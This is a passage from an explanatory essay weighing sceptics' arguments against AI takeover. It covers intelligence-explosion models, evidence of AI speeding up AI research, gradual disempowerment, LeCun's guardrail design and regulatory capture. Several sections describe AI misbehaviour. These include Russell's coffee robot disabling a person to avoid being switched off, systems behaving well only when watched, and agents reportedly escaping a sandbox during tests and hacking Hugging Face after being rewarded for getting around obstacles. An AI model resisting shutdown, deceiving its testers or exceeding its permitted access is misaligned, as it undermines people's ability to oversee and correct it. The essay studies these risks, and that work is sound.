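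Yudkowsky also pointed to the world economy, which uses its own output to grow and has grown exponentially. This is a good reply to the claim that such systems grow only linearly, but exponential growth falls short of an explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. He agreed that scientific progress had recently been roughly linear, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow down a single AI.

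Yudkowsky's most useful example was of AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and who could use computers but not carry out new experiments in physics or biology. Chollet had written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies that these researchers would hardly get anything done sooner. Yudkowsky guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster, rather than a thousand, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. Kelly makes the same objection to thinkism. Even if 50 is far too high, it is hard to believe that the researchers would make progress no faster than before.

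### Millions of AGIs sharing every lesson

By 2025 Chollet was describing millions of AGIs working at once, all drawing on a shared library that he hopes to build. This was much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but Chollet still denied that it would lead to runaway growth.

The picture removes several of the obstacles he listed in 2017. He wrote that scientists have to study for longer as knowledge grows and end up in ever narrower specialties, but a new AGI could start with everything the others knew. He also wrote that a system with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, though a shared memory should help with that. His main argument was that civilizations, not individual minds, improve AI. But millions of AGIs sharing their knowledge would be something like a civilization, and far better than ours at passing on what they knew.

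He can still say that discoveries get harder and experiments take time. In his 2012 model, a self-improving AI makes steady progress instead of stalling if its resources grow exponentially, and does better than that if they grow fast enough. The millions of AGIs could be the extra resources that science needs just to keep up its present pace. This makes his position consistent, but much less certain than his essay's title suggests, because it now depends on research getting harder at least as quickly as the AGIs get better at it.

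### When each doubling gets shorter

A simple model from the economics of growth makes the condition exact. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the effort that goes into research. The percentage growth rate of *S* is

growth rate = *k* × *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, but if researchers duplicate each other's work, *a* is lower. The exponent *b* describes how much harder research gets as the software improves. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.

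As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, better software means more and better researchers, so suppose *R* rises in step with *S*. We can then replace *R* with *S*:

growth rate = *k* × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

Each doubling takes 2^−(*a* − *b*) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*. That factor is about 0.81 when *a* − *b* = 0.3 and about 1.23 when *a* − *b* = −0.3. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

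| *a* − *b* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | 30 years |

In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over five years. Some physical limit would prevent this, but that limit could be very far away. In the last row there is no explosion, but the software still improves a thousandfold within a working lifetime. Linear growth would require *a* − *b* to be −1, so that each doubling took twice as long as the last.

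Chollet's history of science can't establish a value that low, because he never says what he is measuring. If physicists halve their measurement error once per decade, their progress is linear when counted in halvings, but their precision grows exponentially.

The model probably makes an explosion too easy by assuming that research effort rises in step with software. Effort may rise more slowly, because experiments need chips as well as researchers, and software can't copy chips. Suppose labor and chips matter equally, so that *R* is the square root of the product of labor and chips. With a fixed number of chips, four times as much AI labor only doubles *R*, and growth accelerates only if *a*/2 is larger than *b*. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the first version of the model gives an explosion, but this version gives a slowdown because *a*/2 is only 0.4.

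If AI makes 60% of research work instant but Chollet's bottlenecks keep the other 40% as slow as before, a project that used to take 100 days takes 40. Research then runs 2.5 times faster, and making AI better at the work it already does won't raise that figure. If AI later makes half of the remaining work instant too, research runs five times faster than it did originally. A bottleneck prevents an intelligence explosion only if it is something AI can't learn to do or avoid, such as waiting for a long training run on scarce chips.

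### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence on this question improved considerably in the fall of 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

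That last finding bears most directly on Chollet's argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

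Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited this review while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like a company that is speeding up, but METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and some of its findings were unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

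If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because of better methods and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, as in the square-root example above, tripling the output with the same number of chips takes nine times the labor. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

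Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated a lower minimum from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues disagreed. A reader of Kwa's post made the bottleneck argument that if half of a researcher's time went into work other than coding, and the code was useless without that work, then code output could at most double. It rose eightfold, so either the other work held people back less than this assumes, or much of the new code did little for research.

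In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation of Anthropic's speed-up that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and nobody credited AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning training then. METR's team may have seen redacted evidence against this, but the public figures fit both explanations.

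OpenAI's data raise a similar puzzle. After the first stage of training, before a model learns to reason or chat, its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI published a version of this measure for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

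On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the change to a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could use two years of ordinary human research and a large supply of new chips at once. The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artifact. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so the measure misses the gains from later training. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), makes a similar point in a December post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published his company's loss curve and warned that the industry must avoid letting AI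 improve itself without human oversight.

A twofold speed-up is compatible with every row of the table, even if AI caused all of it. The rows differ in whether the next doubling comes sooner than the last, and METR has only about a year of faster progress to study. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this extrapolation naive.

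### The warning and the debate

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They claimed that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Extrapolating from current trends, they tentatively estimated that by mid-2028 AI might carry out research projects lasting months. One company could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. This is close to Chollet's vision of millions of AGIs, but the signers feared that people could lose control and, at the extreme, go extinct.

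They cited Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did double Anthropic's pace, much of the gain must have come from helping with work that people still led.

Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same possibility on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

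Erdil explained that he and Kokotajlo differ over what happens with a fixed supply of chips and data. In a "software-only singularity," better AI would use that supply more efficiently to make still better AI, and the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stopped. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this. In the model's terms, he doubts that *a* − *b* stays above zero for long without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially.

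Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a realistic plan. A 20% chance is large for an event this serious. Someone convinced by Chollet's reasons for doubt could reasonably arrive at an estimate near Erdil's, but the evidence doesn't justify one near zero.

### Losing control slowly

An intelligence explosion would make a takeover easier because people would have less time to react, and the first AI system to benefit could get far ahead of its rivals. Without one, several companies would probably have systems of similar strength, and people could learn from failures while the systems were still weak. This would greatly weaken steps 4 and 5 of the takeover argument, in which AI gains the means to prevail and people fail to correct the problem. It would help less against systems that behave well until they can take over, because companies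 might spend twenty peaceful years giving them control of factories, networks and weapons.

People might also lose control without any AI system planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument needs only steady improvement:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
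2. As AI does more of this better or more cheaply, these institutions depend on people less.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that don't, so even those who dislike the change go along with it.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people elsewhere. Those who earn little, for example, have less say in politics.
5. Eventually people can no longer change course, even if nearly everyone wants to.

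Countries that depend on oil exports roughly illustrate the second step. A government funded by oil has less need to keep its citizens productive and content than one funded by taxes on their wages. AI could put many more governments in that position, and could also do the work of soldiers and officials.

The argument by Kulveit and colleagues has weak points. If AI systems keep following instructions, someone is still giving them, and the result could be rule by a few rich owners rather than a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition constrains the owners, because those who overrule their AI too often will lose to those who don't. That is plausible for trading firms, but less so for a government that faces no serious rival. Voters could also tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for people while they still have the power. Any loss of control would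 take a long time if robots remain as clumsy as LeCun says, since institutions would still need people for physical work.

Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion doesn't address this danger. He argues that civilization as a whole drives improvement, with AI as one more contributor. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that and still ask how much civilization would depend on people once AI made most of the contributions.

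## The claim that advanced AI can be built to stay under control

An intelligence explosion or a slow loss of influence would be less dangerous if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. LeCun thinks engineers can build them that way, and most of his case against takeover depends on this. He denies step 3 of the takeover argument, that some systems will have goals that differ from what people want.

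He calls his design objective-driven AI. It uses a world model, which JEPA is meant to supply, to choose actions.

### A robot, a knife and a person

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, sets out how such a machine would decide what to do:

1. A perception module turns what the sensors pick up into a description of the current state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
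3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to.
4. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal.
5. Guardrail costs measure how dangerous every predicted state along the way is.
6. The planner tries other sequences and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

For *n* actions leading to the predicted states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the total is

*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

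where *T* is the task cost and *G* is the guardrail cost.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a bread knife across the kitchen and cut 20 slices, and a person is standing in the way. The task cost is the number of slices still uncut after five minutes. The guardrail adds 50 if the knife ever comes within arm's reach of someone. With invented numbers, the robot's options might look like this:

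| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the person | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Go around the table | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait until the person leaves | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot goes around the table. If the guardrail applied only to the final state, the robot would walk straight past the person, because the knife ends up safely at the counter.

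The world model can also predict several possible outcomes. If there is a 4% chance that the person will step back towards the table as the robot passes, this adds an average of 2 to the cost of going around. The total of 6 is still the lowest. A robot that plans for the worst case would add the full 50 and wait instead. LeCun's slides allow either method. Planning for the worst case is safer, but it would prevent a robot from ever picking up a knife if it covered every conceivable accident.

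In the 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, LeCun called a prompt a "very weak specification" of what an LLM should do, because the result depends on how the model was trained. He said his own system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails." It would also make an explicit plan before acting. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, argues that this would make the system much easier to interpret, if researchers can understand the world model's internal states. They could then check where the robot expects the knife to be in three seconds, which would be an advantage over today's agents.

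### What the guardrails miss

According to the slides, guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction." But this design only ensures that the machine picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. That plan is safe only if the predictions are accurate and the costs account for everything that matters.

A guardrail applies to predicted states, so it can't catch a danger that the world model leaves out. If the model misses a toddler behind the table, the guardrail adds no penalty for going around the table, and the robot goes ahead. Searching through many plans makes such errors matter more. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 plans, half of them dangerous, and the world model misses the danger in only one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones. Five dangerous plans then look safe. If dangerous plans are quicker than safe ones, as walking past someone is quicker than going around them, the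 planner will choose one of those five. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

A cost is also weaker than a ban. Suppose the kitchen had only one narrow passage, the person never left it, and failing to cut the bread cost 60 points. The robot would walk past the person, because that would cost only 52. Engineers could raise the guardrail cost until no task outweighed it, but they would have to decide how small a risk must be for the robot to ignore it, since almost every action carries some risk.

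Someone also has to think of every guardrail. The rule about arm's reach doesn't cover boiling water, and it doesn't stop the robot from throwing the knife onto the counter or locking the person out of the kitchen. Most people would never think to forbid these things. A weak planner might not find them either, but a strong one searches more widely and is more likely to find a way to achieve its goal that nobody thought to penalize.

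Byrnes makes this criticism in detail in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how human-level AI will work. LeCun's 2022 paper suggested building in drives like those of animals, including hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at other people's joy. Byrnes replies that a robot built to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Leaving out hunger wouldn't be enough, because a machine whose only goal was to design a better solar cell would also have a reason to stay in operation.

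The kinder drives are hard to define. Byrnes imagines that people rate video clips for how happy the humans in them look and whether they are praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict these ratings, and engineers build it into the cost. An AI could then score almost perfectly by strapping people into beds and keeping them drugged and grateful. It might also find odd-looking videos that the network wrongly rates very highly. Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had a different method in mind, since the paper has only a few phrases about it. But simpler rules can fail too. For example, an AI that has to minimize human pain would score perfectly in a world without humans.

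LeCun accepts part of this, saying in the 2025 interview that choosing objectives and guardrails that prevent dangerous behavior is "not a solved problem," though not an infeasible one. So "safe by construction" describes what he hopes the finished design will be, and one of the hardest parts of that design is still missing.

### The coffee robot

LeCun had already debated this with Russell and Bengio in 2019, after he and Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that machines lack the drive to dominate others because they never had to evolve. Russell replied on Facebook that a machine can be dangerous without any such drive. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

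His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *q*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button if *q* is even slightly above zero, without hating anyone or having a survival instinct.

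LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective. He compared this to building cars without brakes, as he had in a 2016 post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The remedy is easy in Russell's example. If disabling a person carries a penalty of *h*, pressing the button is worth 1 − *h*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *h* is larger than *q*. Since *q* can't be more than 1, setting *h* at 2 always works.

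But that penalty covers only the harm somebody thought of. Zador pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that people also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. The robot would need another penalty for that, and further ones for hiding, making copies of itself or talking the person out of switching it off.

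Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation," and that description is accurate for the coffee robot. Showing that capable AI systems in general would seek power requires much more argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading attempts to prove this face five challenges. So the coffee robot example shows that an ordinary goal can lead to a dangerous plan, but not how often this would happen.

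LeCun said that people must be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaves, and didn't claim that they would get every objective right the first time. He said this would be easier than correcting people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. His example was Facebook, where he worked. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, after noticing bad effects.

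Russell thought this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had fixed the problem. They were both right about Facebook, but its software could not resist the change. A system that plans far enough ahead could foresee that people might change its objective, and that it would then achieve less of its current one.

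In his 2022 paper, LeCun makes the basic cost functions unchangeable so that the system can't drift towards bad behavior. That would keep the machine from rewriting its guardrails, but it would also make a bad guardrail harder to fix. He had earlier told Russell and Bengio that part of the objective should be trainable, so that people could correct it as they correct a child. However, a capable system could learn to behave well only when people are watching.

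He also proposed a fallback, a second machine built solely to stop the first. He thought it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. This is true of chess, where the rules limit what the specialist can face. A machine meant to stop a superintelligence would have to anticipate hacking, persuasion and plans no one had seen before, so it would need to be quite general itself. Bengio inferred that Russell also worried that people could get the defenders' objectives wrong.

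Bengio was still fairly calm in 2019. He thought it reasonable to expect a solution, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success where Russell was not. But he ended by objecting that more powerful systems can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives and do more damage, so people may not have much time or warning to correct them. LeCun still has to answer this objection to defend his later arguments.

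### Chollet on goals and autonomy

Chollet denies step 3 for a different reason. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in June 2024 (*François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*) that intelligence is "just a pathfinding ability" and doesn't provide goals, values or the ability to act without human help. He said engineers would have to add all of these deliberately to create a machine like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, which he thought sounded like a bad idea.

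He is right that these are separate things. A map program can find the best route to anywhere and doesn't want to go there. But companies have commercial reasons to add goals and autonomy, and they can do it without intending to build an AI that takes over. They only need to give a capable system a task, some tools and permission to continue on its own.

An AI system that is given a goal also chooses its own subgoals, which worries both Bengio and Hinton. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people," even if nobody involved means any harm. LeCun's design also creates subgoals on purpose. One of his slides breaks a trip from New York to Paris into reaching the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street. He would apply guardrails at every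 level, which addresses Hinton's concern only to the extent that the guardrails work. Chollet's distinction between intelligence and goals doesn't address subgoals.

Chollet also told Carroll that planning for the risks of AGI was "kind of pointless" while nobody knew what it would look like, and that people would make real progress on handling AGI once they started to have it. He said then that no existing technology was on the path to AGI. He now expects it around 2030, so waiting would leave very little time between learning what AGI looks like and having to control it.

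### How jets became safe

LeCun expects people to learn to control AI the way they learned to build safe aircraft. In a slide quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet engine safety in 1920. He reminded Russell that early jetliners lost their wings and that engineers learned from the accidents. In the 2025 interview, he said a dangerous AI failure was about as likely as your next jetliner blowing up.

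That chance is tiny because engineers spent decades finding out what goes wrong. Nobody has done this for objective-driven AI, so LeCun is assuming the work will succeed. Thompson, his interviewer, pointed out that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems have to pass careful tests too, and that chatbots don't have to because they pose little risk of major harm.

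The deeper objection is that a takeover may allow no second try. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and ground the remaining planes, but nobody can order a recall once an AI system has taken control. LeCun discussed this with *Time*, attributing to Yudkowsky the view that a superintelligence with a slight mistake in it will escape as soon as someone turns it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand passengers without testing it, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do.

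He expects to start with machines about as smart as a rat or a cat and improve them gradually. 박 reported that in Seoul in October 2026 he argued that no superhuman system can suddenly appear and dominate people, because AI advances step by step. This is a good answer to the fear of a single disastrous launch, as long as there is no intelligence explosion. Engineers would find many errors in weaker systems, where those errors do little harm.

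Some errors may not show up in weaker systems, though. A cat-level robot can't work out that it is being tested, so its good behavior is weak evidence about a machine that can. A test pilot can fly a new jet at its real altitude and speed, and the jet performs the same whether or not anyone is watching. But no one can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it does. Testers have to use simulated opportunities, which a clever enough system might recognize. Gradual improvement therefore works better against accidental failures than against deliberate deception.

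### The Hugging Face break-in

In his 2024 slides, LeCun proposes solving the alignment problem, how to make AI pursue what people want, through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems." A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep software from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident," CBS News reported.

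LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do," but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed." He blamed poor human oversight and called the incidents "totally preventable."

Much of the evidence supports him. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had seen agents getting out of their test environments weeks before the breakout. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the evaluations it had given them. Nothing in this account suggests that they wanted lasting power, and better security might well have stopped them.

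But his explanation is incomplete. OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the behavior, because models sometimes received rewards after getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) therefore attributes the incident to misalignment in training and evaluation, as well as gaps in OpenAI's safeguards. A stronger sandbox would have contained these agents, but it would not have removed the habit they had learned.

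Nobody asked the agents to break into another company, either. They did it to complete their task. If that counts as doing exactly what they were asked, so does Russell's coffee robot pressing the button. In 2019 LeCun thought that only unbelievably stupid people would give a powerful machine an objective without adequate safeguards. By his own account, OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, has now come close to doing so. OpenAI was not the only careless company, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

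Calling the incident preventable is reassuring only if people will prevent the next one. Step 5 of the takeover argument requires people to fail to correct the problem in time, even if they could have. OpenAI's response is somewhat encouraging. It paused some of its work and delayed a new model while it reconsidered its safety practices, which is the kind of learning from accidents that LeCun expects. OpenAI could learn from this accident because the agents did limited damage and people could still shut them down.

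LeCun can say that these were LLM agents and that his own design would have had guardrails. In his 2024 slides, he called LLMs "not controllable" and said that AI should be safe by design, "not by fine-tuning." He was more relaxed in Seoul, where he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. So he is calm about today's systems mainly because he thinks they are weak, and about future ones because he thinks they will be well designed. But the July agents, which didn't have his design, were already good enough at hacking to get into another company's systems. If companies keep improving agents like these before objective-driven AI works, its guardrails won't protect anyone.

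## Misuse, monopoly and regulatory capture as the dangers named instead

In October 2023 LeCun wrote that the prospect of a few American and Chinese companies controlling AI "keeps me up at night," according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Chollet, Ng and Kelly have also named dangers they take seriously. In most of these dangers, people use AI to deceive, attack or dominate other people, whereas in a takeover an AI system pursues its own goals.

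### Chollet on the newsfeed

Chollet published the essay "What worries me about AI" in March 2018, the month news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on 50 million Facebook users. He was worried about social networks, not superintelligence. Because a social network both measures what its users do and chooses what they see, he thought it could experiment on each of them continuously. It could show someone a post, measure the reaction, adjust the next post and repeat this until the person thinks or votes as the company wants. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes him as writing that existing technology might well be enough for mass political control.

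This would not require any false stories. Suppose a network wants to weaken support for a new tax. When a user writes in favor of it, the network can show her post mainly to people likely to attack it, and show her mainly posts from friends who oppose the tax. She gets angry replies and sees few allies, so she may stop arguing for the tax or start to doubt it.

In a Twitter thread that month, Chollet asked AI researchers not to work with Facebook. VentureBeat pointed out that his employer, Google, also uses AI to choose what people see. When the journalist Glenn Greenwald made a similar point, Chollet answered that essentially nothing about the threat applied to Google. But Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who studies fake news, said that search engines also use popularity to rank content and can reinforce people's biases, according to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?*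 (2018). Chollet's remedy was an "anti-Facebook" that would give users more control.

Kelly was less concerned. When Smith asked him in 2023 about loneliness, political discord and other harms people blame on phones and social networks, he called the problems "overstated" and said one must always ask "compared to what?" (Noahpinion).

Chollet's fear is in tension with his calm about takeover. Persuasion was one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that confers power, and if a newsfeed can control a country's politics, an AI system would not need to be superintelligent to do the same. Chollet can still say that the newsfeed serves the company's goals and not its own. But he has conceded much of step 4 of the takeover argument, so his case depends on step 3.

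### LeCun and Ng on regulatory capture

LeCun addressed his October 2023 post to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whose warnings he thought were helping lobbyists for Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Tangermann reports in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* that LeCun accused the three executives of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry." Regulatory capture here means that leading firms shape the rules to burden their rivals.

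These rivals were mostly developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ng made the same charge that month in the *Australian Financial Review*. According to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were spreading fear of extinction, which had become "a weapon for lobbyists."

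Some of the companies' statements support this. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that it would be unwise to open-source extremely powerful AI, but he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side." Altman told lawmakers that he didn't want to slow down startups or open source, though they would still have to "comply with things" (both quoted in Fortune, 2023).

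LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its models in a largely automated attack. According to The Stack, he said the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

By October 2026, LeCun was calling Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). This differs from accusing him of insincerity, because a deluded man believes his own warnings. But regulatory capture doesn't require insincerity. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays served both Baptists, who objected to the sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, whose competitors had to close. Amodei could likewise have moral reasons for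 his warnings, commercial reasons or both.

None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, because companies can profit from rules against real dangers, as smoke alarm makers profit from fire codes. The charge also does little to explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google partly to speak freely, or Bengio, who spent his career at a university.

### How a rule can favor large firms

The simplest way is through a fixed cost. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for audits, lawyers and safety tests that cost $10 million a year, whatever the firm's size. With invented figures, two firms might fare like this:

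| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million |
| Result after the law | $1.99 billion profit | $6 million loss |

Complying with the law costs the large firm 0.1% of its revenue and the small firm 50%. If the small firm closes and the large one takes over all its customers at the same profit margin, the large firm gains only $4 million a year, less than it spends on complying. But if cheap or free rivals had forced the large firm to cut its prices by 1%, getting rid of them would be worth about $100 million a year. Free open models are therefore a more likely target than small companies as such.

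Licensing delays hurt startups more than established companies. A startup that spends $2 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $6 million from investors to survive a three-month review, while an established company can keep selling its current models. Officials may also depend on the largest companies for expert advice on what the tests should measure.

Limits on open weights work differently. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that runs the model on its own servers could comply, but one that has published the weights could not. Startups would also lose the free models they build products on.

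Lawmakers can largely remove the first burden by exempting small firms. If the law in the table applied only above $500 million in revenue, the small firm would pay nothing. But an exemption based on size would not help Meta publish a model or help a startup that depended on that model.

### Whether the policy fights bore out the fear

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, cited LeCun in warning that the order might help big companies shut out competitors.

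LeCun and Ng were among more than 1,800 people who signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published around the same time. The signers admitted that malicious people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. In a letter the following March, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

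In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The government did not impose the feared restrictions, and the campaign against them may be part of the reason.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic harm from AI, is a better test because its text was specific. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued developers over disasters. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun and Ng opposed it.

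Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, although the capture theory predicts that the largest companies would have welcomed it. Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The $100 million threshold also spared almost every startup the fixed cost. Open models were a harder case. Amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, but a company like Meta might still have had to answer for what other people did with a cheaply modified copy of its model. That risk could have discouraged the company from publishing the model.

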